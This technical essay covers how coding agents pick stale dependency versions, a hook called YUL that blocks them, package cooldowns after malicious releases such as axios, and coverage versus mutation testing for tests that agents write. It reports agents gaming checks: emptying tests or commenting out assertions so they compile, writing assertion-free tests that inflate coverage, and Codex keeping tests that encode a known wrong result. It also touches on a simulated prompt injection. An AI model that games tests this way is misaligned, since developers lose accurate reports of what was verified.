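The rule about missing packages doesn't help once somebody has registered the name. Spracklen and colleagues raised this objection to all such checks in 2024, noting that an attacker may have registered a name after seeing models invent it. If someone published malware as `numpyfast`, YUL would accept its latest release. It would also accept the latest release of `tabula` from an agent that needed `tabula-py`. Schipper looked up four names that a research paper had given as examples of model inventions, and all four were on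 PyPI. Some tools block packages listed in a malware database, but this helps only after someone has discovered the malware.

The rule does work when nobody has registered the package name. Sharma and colleagues asked Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package and told it not to check the registry, as an attacker's hidden instruction might. The agent obeyed, and YUL blocked the edit.

### The experiment

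The experiment had 60 tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems: PyPI (Python), npm (JavaScript), Cargo (Rust), Go modules (Go), Maven (Java and related languages) and GitHub Actions (GitHub's CI service). Each task was based on one of the ecosystem's ten most downloaded packages, but the prompt described only a feature and never mentioned a package. One prompt asked for a Python project for "heavy numerical array and matrix computations", for which numpy is the obvious choice.

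Two agents did every task three times with YUL and three times without it, making 720 runs. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode, an open-source harness, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The analysis excludes roughly a fifth of the runs because the agent never declared the expected package, often because it wrote the feature itself.

Without YUL, Opus declared a stale version in 42 of 146 runs (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%). With YUL, the agents' first attempts declared a stale version about as often, in 42 of 144 and 54 of 148 runs (the matching counts are a coincidence). But after YUL's feedback, 39 of those 42 Opus runs and 52 of those 54 DeepSeek runs ended with the latest release.

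| Ecosystem | Opus: stale without YUL | DeepSeek: stale without YUL | Opus: stale attempts corrected with YUL | DeepSeek: stale attempts corrected with YUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 5 of 6 | 22 of 22 |
| Cargo | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 | no stale attempts | no stale attempts |
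| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 | no stale attempts | no stale attempts |

The overall percentages depend heavily on GitHub Actions. Without it, the stale share falls to 12 of 116 runs for Opus (10%) and 24 of 109 for DeepSeek (22%). A team that rarely edits its CI configuration can expect rates closer to these. The three repetitions gave almost the same counts, which suggests that the same tasks went wrong each time. If so, the evidence is closer to 50 independent cases per agent than to 140.

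Sharma and colleagues argue that asking an agent to use the latest release sometimes works but guarantees nothing, yet no group of runs in the experiment had such an instruction. The failed safety instruction in the experiment by Wang and colleagues is weak evidence against such instructions, because those models, unlike an agent, could not look anything up. A line such as "always add packages with the package manager's command" might by itself prevent many stale versions, so how much YUL adds to a good instruction file is unknown.

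### Why GitHub Actions was always stale and npm never was

The difference comes from each ecosystem's tools. In Python and JavaScript, agents usually add a package with a command such as `uv add` or `npm install`, which looks up the latest release in the registry and writes it into the manifest, so the agent gets the right version without having to know it. In a few Python runs, the agent typed the declaration by hand but used an open-ended range that allows the latest release. The clean npm result comes from only 17 runs, because the agents did most of the npm tasks without the expected package.

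GitHub Actions has no such command. A team describes its CI run in a workflow file, which can include steps that others have published. For example, the line `actions/checkout@v4` includes a step that fetches the code. The agent has to type the version itself, and in all 60 runs without YUL it typed an old one from memory. The publisher moves the `v4` tag to new releases in the 4 series but never to version 5 or later, and the latest release at the time was 7.0.1.

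The Cargo and Maven results fit the same explanation. The Cargo runs with outdated versions were those in which an agent typed a version instead of running `cargo add`. For Maven, Opus looked up versions in the registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, while DeepSeek did so in only 14. In all three runs of one task, DeepSeek wrote version 5.11.4 of the testing package junit-jupiter when the latest was 6.1.3.

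Looking up the version did not always help. DeepSeek twice consulted a search service whose index was out of date. In another run, it found that the latest release of a database connector was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

Some of the stale versions were sensible choices. One task involved a project for Java 7, which is very old, and both agents usually chose an old release of the Kotlin language that still supports it. In a Go task, they picked an older release of a package because later ones needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. The 29% and 39% include these choices as well as the versions that the models misremembered.

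### The five failures

With YUL, five of the 96 runs with a stale first attempt did not end on the latest release. In two Opus runs, YUL missed the problem because the agent had declared `windows-sys = "0.59"` in a part of the Cargo manifest that YUL's parser does not read, one that applies only to one kind of Windows system. YUL's developers can fix this, because a Cargo manifest has a fixed set of places for dependencies. Some older Python projects declare dependencies in `setup.py`, which is a program. In one DeepSeek run, `setup.py` assembled the list with the line `TEST_REQUIRES.append("mock")`, and YUL can't determine the result of such code without running it.

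In a third Opus run, the agent kept an older release for compatibility. Sharma and colleagues count this choice as a failure of YUL, but if the agent was right about the constraint, the error was in the rule.

In the last two, DeepSeek at first rejected correct version numbers when YUL recommended releases that came out after the model's training. In one run, its reasoning stated that "v7 doesn't exist" and that the message could be a prompt injection, which is text planted in an agent's input to make it do something its user did not ask for. It suspected manipulation in 9 of the 30 GitHub Actions runs with YUL and in two Maven runs, though it usually accepted the correction in the end. In one case, it did so after checking the recommended versions against GitHub's records.

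The suspicion is understandable. For GitHub Actions, YUL recommends a commit identifier, a long string of letters and digits that specifies an exact version of the code, and an unexplained message telling an agent to install code by such an identifier looks much like a real attack. OpenCode returned YUL's message as an error from the file-writing tool, without saying where it came from. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook, and its system prompt tells the model to treat them as the user's own words. Opus never voiced suspicion. Sharma and colleagues think the labelling explains this, which fits Xu and Wu's point that developers train models to rank instructions above tool output. But the two agents differed in both model and harness, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Running DeepSeek in a harness that labels the message would help settle this.

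### Whether YUL guarantees anything

Sharma and colleagues' two Cargo runs contradict their claim that YUL "guarantees that no stale dependency is ever written, downloaded and executed". It seems defensible to claim only that YUL blocks a stale declaration if the agent makes it through a tool call that YUL inspects, in a form that YUL can parse, and if the registry reports the latest release correctly.

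In the other three failures, YUL flagged the version, but the agent did not switch to the recommended one. A hook can reject bad lines repeatedly without getting a good one, so the 93% and 96% also depend on whether the model accepts the message and can act on it.

Ranges are a bigger problem for the guarantee because they affect declarations that YUL accepts. Suppose the booking site's manifest says `pandas>=2` and its lockfile records version 2.2.3. YUL passes the declaration because the range includes 3.0.6, but CI installs 2.2.3 from the lockfile. The same can happen without a lockfile if the machine's Python version is too old for pandas 3, because the installer then picks the newest compatible release. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may therefore understate how often projects install a stale release and overstate how often YUL prevents it.

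A manifest also leaves out most of what a project installs. The spreadsheet package's own dependencies typically appear only in the lockfile, which YUL does not check for old versions. YUL's approval is also valid only at the time of writing, since `numpy==2.5.4` becomes stale as soon as the next release comes out. To find out which versions the site runs, the team would have to check the lockfile in CI, and keep checking it even when nobody has changed the code.

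## Which version a check should require

YUL blocks any declaration that excludes the latest release, so it treats the latest release as the right one to install. Often it is. But people use "up to date" for four different properties, and a release can have some of them without the others:

- It is the newest stable release in the registry.
- It has no known vulnerabilities, meaning that no public advisory lists it as affected by a security flaw.
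- It is compatible, meaning that the project builds and works correctly with it.
- It is old enough that somebody would probably have noticed any malicious code in it.

The newest release of a package may be too new to trust. In March 2026, an attacker posing as a company founder invited the lead maintainer of Axios, a popular JavaScript package for sending web requests, to an online meeting and tricked them into installing malware that exposed their npm account. According to the maintainer's timeline, reproduced in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), the attacker published version 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on March 31, with an extra dependency that installed a remote access trojan (a program that lets an outsider control the computer). It stayed on npm until 03:15. For almost three hours, a check that required the newest release would have rejected version 1.14.0 and required the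 version that installed the trojan.

The newest release can also have a known vulnerability. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, traced security flaws in Java packages from the Maven ecosystem. Of the 593 flaws with complete dates, 17.9% appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database before a fixed release existed. Projects then had no fix to install for anywhere from a few days to more than four months.

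A release without known vulnerabilities may be incompatible with the project. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, found that 36.8% of the vulnerable versions that coding agents chose could be fixed only by upgrading to a new major version, which may break existing code. A fix released this morning is also too new for anyone to have examined it.

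### Pins, ranges, lockfiles and hashes

A manifest can name an exact version, called a pin, or a range. In npm, `7.5.4` is a pin. The range `~1.21.0` allows versions from 1.21.0 up to but not including 1.22.0, and `^8.3.5` allows 8.3.5 and later versions below 9.0.0. These ranges rely on semantic versioning, a convention in which only releases that change the first number may break code that uses the package, but maintainers don't always follow it.

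A lockfile works only for the project that contains it. If the maintainers of a spreadsheet package commit a lockfile, it has no effect on the sites that install their package.

For GitHub Actions, a team can pin a commit hash, an identifier computed from the code and its history. Whoever controls the publisher's account can move a tag such as `v4` to different code, but can't do the same with a hash. But people can't tell from a hash which version it is, and the team gets no fixes until someone replaces the hash.

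Besides an old lockfile or Python version, another package can also cause a range that admits the latest release to install an older one. Suppose the booking site's manifest contains `pandas>=2` and `sheetwriter>=1.4` (an invented package), and the latest pandas is 3.0.6:

1. The site's own range admits every pandas release from 2.0.0 to 3.0.6.
2. The installer looks up what sheetwriter needs. Every release so far requires `pandas>=2.1,<3`.
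3. A Python environment holds only one version of pandas, so the installer needs a version *v* that satisfies both ranges, which means 2.1 ≤ *v* < 3.
4. The newest such release is 2.3.3. The installer downloads it and records it in the lockfile.
5. A month later, a new release of sheetwriter drops the upper limit. CI keeps installing pandas 2.3.3 until somebody updates the lockfile.

A check that reads only the manifest passes the site throughout.

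### What pinning protects

Pinning every package in the manifest looks like a good defence against malicious releases because it seems to stop new versions from being installed automatically. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) tested this in *Pinning Is Futile*, using 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories that use npm. They worked out which packages npm would have installed at five dates over a year, once with each project's real manifest and once with every direct dependency pinned. They then counted the dependencies, direct or indirect, that still had a version range, since a malicious update could enter through any of them.

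Pinning helped small projects but harmed large ones. In the statistical model that He and colleagues fitted, pinning changes the logarithm of one plus the number of open ranges by about −0.519 + 0.084 ln *n*, where *n* is the number of packages installed. That is about 12% fewer open ranges for 100 packages, but about 13% more for 2,000. The effect switches from a decrease to an increase at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub repositories were at least that large.

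The increase comes from the way npm resolves conflicts. When two packages need the same third package, npm looks for one version that suits both. If the site pins one of the two at an old release, there may be no such version, so npm installs two copies. Each copy can bring its own dependencies, most of which are specified as version ranges. Most other package managers don't install duplicates, so pinning probably causes little of this harm there, though it also has little benefit.

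Pinned projects also had more packages with known vulnerabilities, an average of 2.70 compared with 2.13. The simulation assumed that nobody updated the pins, so a team with an update bot would do better. The researchers recommend committing the lockfile instead, which also freezes indirect dependencies. Only 44% of the repositories had committed one.

A lockfile was enough to protect existing users of axios from the malicious release, according to SANS, a security training organisation, but it could not protect a project adding axios for the first time. Datadog's *axios npm supply chain compromise* explains that the release carried npm's `latest` tag, so `npm install axios` fetched it. An agent that followed the good habit of adding packages by command would have installed the trojan and recorded it in the lockfile.

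### The argument for always taking the latest release

The argument has three premises:

1. Old releases contain security flaws that later ones fix.
2. Maintainers usually release the fix before the flaw becomes public, so a project that waits for an advisory updates too late.
3. A new release is less likely to do harm than an old one.

Few dispute the first. Sharma and colleagues cite a study in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. Some of that difference may be because teams that neglect updates also neglect other things.

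The premise about timing has strong support. In the Maven data from Hasan and colleagues, the fixed release came out before the public record for about 82% of flaws. In more than half of these cases, nothing in the fix mentioned a vulnerability, so it looked like an ordinary update. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that 83.4% of npm vulnerabilities were fixed before the vulnerabilities were published. Attackers can use this interval because the corrected code is public and reveals what was wrong. *PoCEvolve* (2026), which describes a way to generate working exploits from such fixes, puts the median gap between the fix and the public record at 18 days.

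The comparison of harms is less certain. Malicious updates are rarer than ordinary vulnerabilities, but He and colleagues consider them more worrying, because many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit while malicious code can do damage as soon as it is installed. The argument seems to me — 

on these premises — to support routine updates within days of a release, but none of the three requires installing it within the hour.

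### The argument for a waiting period

A cooldown is a rule against adopting a release until it has been public for a set number of days. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Woodruff, 2025) popularised the idea as a defence against malicious releases. The update bot Renovate had offered such a delay since 2019, but it did so because npm lets maintainers withdraw a package within 72 hours.

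The argument's premise is that attackers often reach projects through new releases of trusted packages. Axios is one example. Another is the September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that those malicious versions were available for roughly two hours.

A cooldown also works only if somebody discovers the malicious code before the wait ends. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined had a window of opportunity of less than a week. This evidence is biased towards quick discoveries, because nobody can count attacks that remain hidden. GitHub concedes that a cooldown does little against a dormant backdoor.

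Cooldowns also assume that attacks will be discovered without the help of the people who wait. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that they work only because others install the release first and get hacked. It proposes that registries hold every new release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it, which would protect even people who never set up a cooldown. But the objection overstates how much cooldowns rely on victims, since scanners can already examine a release as soon as it is public. Outsiders first detected the axios attack about 40 minutes after publication, although it is unclear from the timeline whether a scanner or an infected user found it.

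Finally, waiting must prevent more harm than it causes. Since July 2026, the update bot Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing a new release, but it still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). A fix that has no advisory yet has to wait like any other release. Hasan and colleagues found that projects adopted a fixed release after a median of 10.4 days with Dependabot's version updates configured and 110.6 days without Dependabot. Teams that configure a bot may be more careful anyway, but a week's wait is short compared with that 100-day gap.

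The right length for a cooldown is unknown. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them adopted a cooldown, and none had abandoned it entirely by the end. Seven days was the most common general delay, in 64.3% of the configurations that set one. Its popularity may be little evidence of its merits, because 43 of the 135 repositories acted on a warning from a security linter. The paper's example of such a linter, zizmor, flags anything shorter than seven days by default. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that their data do not show either three or seven days to be optimal.

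### Update bots, scanners and install-time guards

Teams have three common kinds of tool for finding bad versions, and each works at a different time and from different information.

| Tool | When it acts | What it consults | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update bot | On a schedule, after the manifest reaches the repository | The project's declared versions and the registry's releases | Anything the agent installed and ran before that |
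| Vulnerability scanner | Typically in CI or on a schedule | The project's packages and a database of advisories | Flaws and malware that nobody has reported |
| Install-time guard | When an install command runs | The requested packages and a malware database | Stale releases, and malware not yet in the database |

The axios attack shows why the timing matters. A bot without a cooldown could have proposed version 1.14.1 within minutes, but a guard could have blocked it only after the guard's database listed the release. A scan afterwards was too late and could be misleading. The malicious dependency left behind a clean manifest, and npm's own scanner, `npm audit`, does not reveal the infection, according to the United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*.

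A package manager with a cooldown could have refused the release based on its age alone. npm added this option in February 2026, and the main Python installers have it too. But *package managers need to cool down* found no cooldown option for Maven, and describes ways around the cooldown in other tools. Ruby's Bundler, for instance, does not apply the wait to versions already in the lockfile. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot counts from the date of the tagged commit, so a release published yesterday from code committed 100 days ago passes immediately.

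Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out that an accidental flaw can remain in a package long after any cooldown ends, so a team still needs a scanner.

### What agents do in real repositories

Singla and colleagues analysed 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests by agents and humans, from 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already publicly known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for humans. A fixed release was available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices, so a program could have caught most of them by checking an advisory database.

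The agents' vulnerable versions also tended to be further out of date than the humans'. Upgrading to a fixed release required a new major version in 36.8% of cases for agents and 12.9% for humans. We would expect this if agents recall old versions from training.

Overall, agents introduced vulnerabilities in 924 changes and fixed them in 826, while humans introduced them in 659 and fixed them in 1,975. These totals probably differ because the two groups did different kinds of work, as well as because they made different choices. Human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two for agents, which suggests that the human sample includes many bulk updates. Singla and colleagues treat the human figures only as context because they don't know whether the two groups had similar tasks.

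Twist and Zhang, using much of the same data, found that agents rarely add dependencies but usually specify a version when they do. The share of these dependencies with a version ranges from 46.9% in C# to 100% in TypeScript and Go. This share doesn't measure whether the version was a good one, because `==1.2` and `>=1.0` both count, however old the release.

The estimate that only 1.3% of agent pull requests add a dependency may be too low. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 new dependencies, whereas the percentages that Singla and colleagues report imply about 24,000 additions by agents. Singla and colleagues covered more languages but only about a quarter more agent pull requests, which can hardly explain a tenfold difference. Only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript pull requests added a package, which is suspicious in an ecosystem known for its many small packages. The larger count could also be inflated,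 for example if it includes the same package once for each manifest in a repository.

### A policy that a program could apply

A program can combine the four properties by using three of them to filter the releases and then requiring the newest one left:

```
for each package that the change adds or updates:
    fits     = stable releases that the language version, the other
               packages and any approved limits allow
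    safe     = releases in fits with no known vulnerability or malware
    eligible = releases in safe that are at least 7 days old,
               or that a security advisory names as the fix
    if eligible is empty:
        block, and ask a person to decide
    if the lockfile's version is not the newest in eligible:
        block, and name the version to use
```

For the booking site, this rule accepts pandas 2.3.3 as long as sheetwriter excludes version 3. On the night of the axios attack, it would have required an earlier axios release. If all of a package's releases are less than a week old, the rule would refer the package to a person, which gives some protection against a hallucinated name that an attacker has just registered.

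The check must read the approved limits from the shared codebase, because an agent could otherwise avoid an upgrade by writing `pandas<3` into its own change. It should count the seven days back from when the pull request was opened. Otherwise, a sound change could fail overnight because another release turned seven days old. The exception for security fixes covers only the release named in the advisory, not others the maintainers published that day. The rule examines only packages that a change touches, so the team also needs a daily scan of the whole lockfile, with updates in separate pull requests.

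The check belongs in CI, where the lockfile shows what the site will install. But CI runs after the agent has installed the packages on the developer's machine, so the package manager on that machine needs the same seven-day setting.

This policy gives up some protection in return for avoiding fresh malicious releases. Fixes without an advisory arrive up to a week late, and an attacker who studies the corrected code can exploit the flaw during that week. Malicious code that stays hidden for longer than a week still gets through. Someone also has to spend time approving each limit and deciding what to do when no release qualifies.

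Compatibility is the property the program handles worst. It can read the limits that packages declare, but a release can satisfy all of them and still put the wrong dates in the exported spreadsheet. Only running the site's code with the new version would reveal the error, so the policy is safe to automate only to the extent that the project's tests would detect such errors.

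## Coverage thresholds and what they fail to measure

A CI run can pass even when its tests would miss wrong dates in the exported spreadsheet, because tests that check nothing also pass. Many teams therefore also measure coverage and block a pull request when it is too low. Coverage takes little extra work to collect, since the tests have to run anyway and a tool only needs to record which lines ran.

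### Line, branch and changed-line coverage

Three formulas are in common use:

```
line coverage         = lines that ran / lines that can run
branch coverage       = branch outcomes that occurred / possible branch outcomes
changed-line coverage = changed lines that ran / changed lines that can run
```

Comments and blank lines can't run, so they don't count toward line coverage. A branch is a point where the code can continue in more than one way, and a simple `if` has two outcomes, true and false. Branch coverage is stricter than line coverage. If an `if` has no `else`, a test in which the condition is true can run every line without trying the false outcome, giving 100% line coverage but only 50% branch coverage.

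Project-wide coverage is a poor measure of how well a single change is tested. Suppose the booking site has 20,000 executable lines and its tests run 17,000 of them, or 85%. If an agent's pull request adds 100 untested lines, its changed-line coverage is 0%, but project-wide coverage falls only to 84.6% and still passes an 80% threshold.

To enforce a threshold, CI runs the tests with a coverage tool, calculates the share of changed lines that ran, and fails the job if that share is too low. For example, if 38 of 50 changed lines ran, coverage is 76%, and a threshold of 80% blocks the merge until the tests run at least two more. Most coverage tools also let developers exclude lines with a comment, so these comments need the same controls as comments that suppress linter warnings.

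The threshold guarantees that at least 80% of the changed lines ran at least once in a passing test run. This is useful because no test can detect a fault in a line it never runs, so low coverage is good evidence that code is untested. But ten of the 50 lines may never have run, and these are often error handling, which is hard to reach. Coverage also can't detect missing code. If the agent didn't write code to handle cancelled bookings, the tool has no line to report as uncovered.

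### Full coverage without any checking

Suppose the site refunds the full price when a guest cancels at least seven days before arrival, and half the price after that:

```
def refund(price, days_left):
    if days_left >= 7:
        return price
    return price * 0.5
```

An agent could write this test:

```
def test_refund():
    refund(100, 10)
    refund(100, 2)
```

The two calls run every line and take both branches, so line and branch coverage are 100%. But the test contains no assertion (a statement that compares a result with the expected one and fails if they differ), so it would fail only if the function crashed.

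Breaking code on purpose is one way to find out what its tests can detect. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change, such as `>` in place of `>=`. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. If every test passes on the mutant, the mutant survives. The mutation score is the fraction of compiling mutants that the tests kill.

Adding assertions to the same two calls (10 days should give 100, and 2 days should give 50) improves the test a lot. It still misses mistakes at the boundary, which these two assertions detect:

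```
def test_refund_boundary():
    assert refund(100, 7) == 100
    assert refund(100, 6) == 50
```

The table gives each test's result on five mutants.

| Mutant | 10 and 2 days, no assertions | 10 and 2 days, assertions | 7 and 6 days, assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | passes | passes | fails |
| `>=` becomes `<` | passes | fails | fails |
| `7` becomes `6` | passes | passes | fails |
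| `return price` becomes `return 0` | passes | fails | fails |
| `*` becomes `/` | passes | fails | fails |
| **Mutation score** | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| **Line and branch coverage** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some mutants survive because no test runs the line they change. *MuMuTestUp* (2026), a system in which models update old tests, treats these as a sign of missing coverage. It treats mutants that survive on a line the tests run as a sign of weak assertions. The boundary mutants show that survival also depends on the choice of inputs.

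A mutant can also survive because its change has no effect. For example, a function might return the later of two dates by returning `a` if `a > b` and `b` otherwise. Changing `>` to `>=` affects which variable it returns only when the dates are equal, so the result is the same. Testers call this an equivalent mutant. No test can kill it, and no program can identify all such mutants, so even a perfect set of tests may score below 100%.

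### Coverage as a target

Suppose the team tells an agent that its pull request needs passing tests and 80% coverage of changed lines. Two calls to `refund` with no assertions give all the coverage that the function can contribute. Adding an assertion can't improve either measure, and it may make the test fail, leaving the agent to work out whether the test or the code is wrong. Human developers have the same incentive to leave assertions out, but an agent can produce far more tests than anyone will read. The consultancy Thoughtworks warns in *Mutation testing* (2026) that superficial AI-written tests make coverage easier to inflate.

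*LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation* (Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein, 2026) reports a similar result with a different target, compilation. Four models wrote tests for a component of SAP HANA, a commercial database whose code is not public, and revised them in response to compiler errors for up to ten rounds. By the end, two to three times as many tests compiled, but often because the models had emptied the tests or commented out assertions.

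GPT-5's tests, the best in that experiment, ran 61% of the lines and killed 25% of the mutants. A reduced set of SAP's own human-written tests had a similar gap, running 67% of the lines and killing 30% of the mutants, so such a gap need not come from shortcuts.

Coverage targets can also affect which tests a model writes. According to *MIST-RL* (2026), models trained with a reward for total coverage learn to write redundant tests for easy targets. The paper's own training method rewards a test only if it kills a mutant that earlier tests missed. The argument about incentives is plausible, but none of these studies compared the tests that a coding agent writes with and without a coverage threshold, so nobody knows how large the effect is.

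### How well coverage predicts fault detection

Researchers questioned coverage as a measure of test quality long before models wrote tests. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) compared the coverage of test suites for large Java programs with their ability to kill mutants. Suites with higher coverage killed more mutants, but much of this was because they contained more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was typically low to moderate, according to a summary by It Will Never Work in Theory (2021), a site that reviews software research.

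Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the analysis in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, using tests written by 11 models, most of them from 2025. The models wrote about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had each once contained a real bug. A suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed method and failed on the buggy one.

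When the models worked from the fixed code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model configurations. Among test suites by the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. The lower figure is more relevant to a team that uses one agent, because its merge gate mostly compares work by the same model. This correlation may be low partly because Zhao and colleagues compared random samples of 100 methods, which probably differed little in average coverage.

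When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to bug detection, both within and across models. One buggy method compared two pieces of text and wrongly returned false if they had the same characters but different data types. A model that saw this version wrote a test that expected false. Such a test raises coverage, but it passes on the buggy code and would fail if the bug were fixed. An agent that writes tests for its own new code can make the same mistake whenever that code is wrong.

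Projects with similar coverage can also differ a lot in what their tests detect. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the existing tests of ten open-source agent systems for the code that processes a model's output. In Aider, OpenHands and OpenClaw, the tests ran between 54% and 57% of that code's lines, but killed 35%, 42% and 53% of the mutants respectively. Kimi Code's tests were the best of the ten, running 93% of the lines and killing 71% of the mutants.

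### TestSuiteBench

An agent that starts a new product has no correct code to copy expected results from, so it must derive its tests from a description. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measured this ability on 165 open-source command-line applications written in Rust, Go, C or C++. Each application came with a reference test suite, with a median of 679 tests. The researchers had an agent turn this suite into a written specification, then refined the text until few failures were due to gaps or contradictions in it. The median specification is about 5,600 words.

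Each application also has an average of 74 mutants. Each mutant violates one requirement in the specification, whereas general-purpose mutation tools change symbols in the code without regard to its purpose. Most of the mutants are hard to detect by accident, since 73% of them fail exactly one reference test.

The agents saw only the specification and had to write a complete test suite. A test was valid if it passed on the reference application, and only valid tests could kill mutants. In a separate task, the same agents built the application from the specification, and the researchers ran the reference tests on the result.

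| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Reference tests its implementation passed | Cost of writing one test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

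Unclear specifications don't explain the low mutation scores. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the reference application and see the correct output, its share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

One cause was the number of tests, at least for Sol, which wrote about a fifth as many as the reference suites contain. Opus wrote only 9% fewer than the reference suites. The tests also left out combinations of inputs. For example, one specification requires a search command to accept several files, and a mutant ignores every file after the first. Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Opus used two files and caught it.

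Other tests had loose assertions. Opus wrote one that requested a script for the Elvish command shell but checked only that the result was long and mentioned the program's commands. The test still passed when a mutant returned a script for a different shell.

More reasoning effort helped somewhat, raising Sol's mutation score from 31.3% at its lowest setting to 46.5% at a higher one that cost about five times as much. Combining the tests of Opus, Sol and Gemini helped less. Together, they killed 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus's tests alone, counted the same way.

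Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify, but the two scores measure tasks of different difficulty. An ordinary loop over the files handles the second file correctly even if the programmer never thinks about it, whereas a tester has to think of trying a second file. The reference suite kills every mutant by construction, so there is no figure for what a human team would achieve from the same specification. The researchers also deliberately chose mutants that few tests detect, and these may not resemble the mistakes programmers make.

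Real specifications are rarely this detailed, and Sol's mutation score on 30 of the applications fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when Sol worked from the developers' own documentation. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the best current scores are probably higher.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, found a similar weakness in a much smaller experiment with three services. The agent's programs were correct, but its tests missed some of the 46 faults the researchers later planted in the programs. They point out that an agent can implement a specification correctly and still test only the behaviour it considered, so a later change that breaks something else goes unnoticed.

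### Agents' tests compared with human ones

*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared the assertions in Python test files from pull requests by agents and by people. It counted an assertion as strong if it checked something specific, such as an exact value, and as weak if it checked only that a value existed or was true. Strong assertions made up 88.1% of the assertions in the human files and 85.4% of those in a random sample of the same number of agent files. The researchers had expected a clear gap. Agents also tested common edge cases more often, using zero as an input in 27.7% of cases, compared with 11.2% for humans.

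This is weak evidence that the two groups write equally good assertions. The program that classified the assertions did not recognise the plain `assert` statements common in pytest, a popular Python testing tool. It found assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the agents' files, and Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates a direct comparison. It also did not check whether the expected value was right, so an assertion with an exact but wrong value counted as strong.

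Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* because they ran the tests. They removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, and changed names and comments to make it harder for the models to reproduce tests from memory. They then had three agents write new tests.

| Author of the tests | Line coverage | Mutation score | Mutation score, large projects | Average number of tests | Vacuous tests |
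|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 92.6% | 81.8% | 75.2% | 299 | 13.5% |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 91.3% | 77.6% | 64.7% | 162 | 12.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 72.4% | 54.6% | 47 | 8.1% |
| Humans | 76.2% | 62.5% | 56.6% | 263 | 10.7% |

A vacuous test is one that still passes after the researchers replace every function's body with code that does nothing. Agents wrote such tests about as often as humans did. Overall, the agents' tests scored much higher than the human tests, but the lead was smaller in projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, where Codex scored slightly below the human tests. Many commercial codebases are much larger and may have better human tests.

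Opus 5 killed 81.8% of the mutants in Pasternak and colleagues' study and 55.5% in TestSuiteBench. The results are compatible because Pasternak and colleagues let the agents read and run the code, and used generic mutants that any of several tests might kill. A mutation score therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers made the mutants, and a team can't take its threshold from someone else's results.

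Pasternak and colleagues also examined 675 Codex runs. Of these, 55.7% showed no sign of coverage measurement, so Codex had passing tests but no information about which code they had missed. In 11.1%, it kept a test whose expected result was wrong or too weak. For example, it found that a geometry library's formula gave twice the correct area for a circle, then wrote a test that required the doubled area. The instructions forbade changing the library and required every test to pass, but Codex could have left that assertion out.

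In another project, Codex first expected a clear error message about missing inputs. The function instead failed later, in a subtraction on the missing values, and Codex changed the test to expect that error. (The opposite problem, code bent to fit a test, belongs to the next section.)

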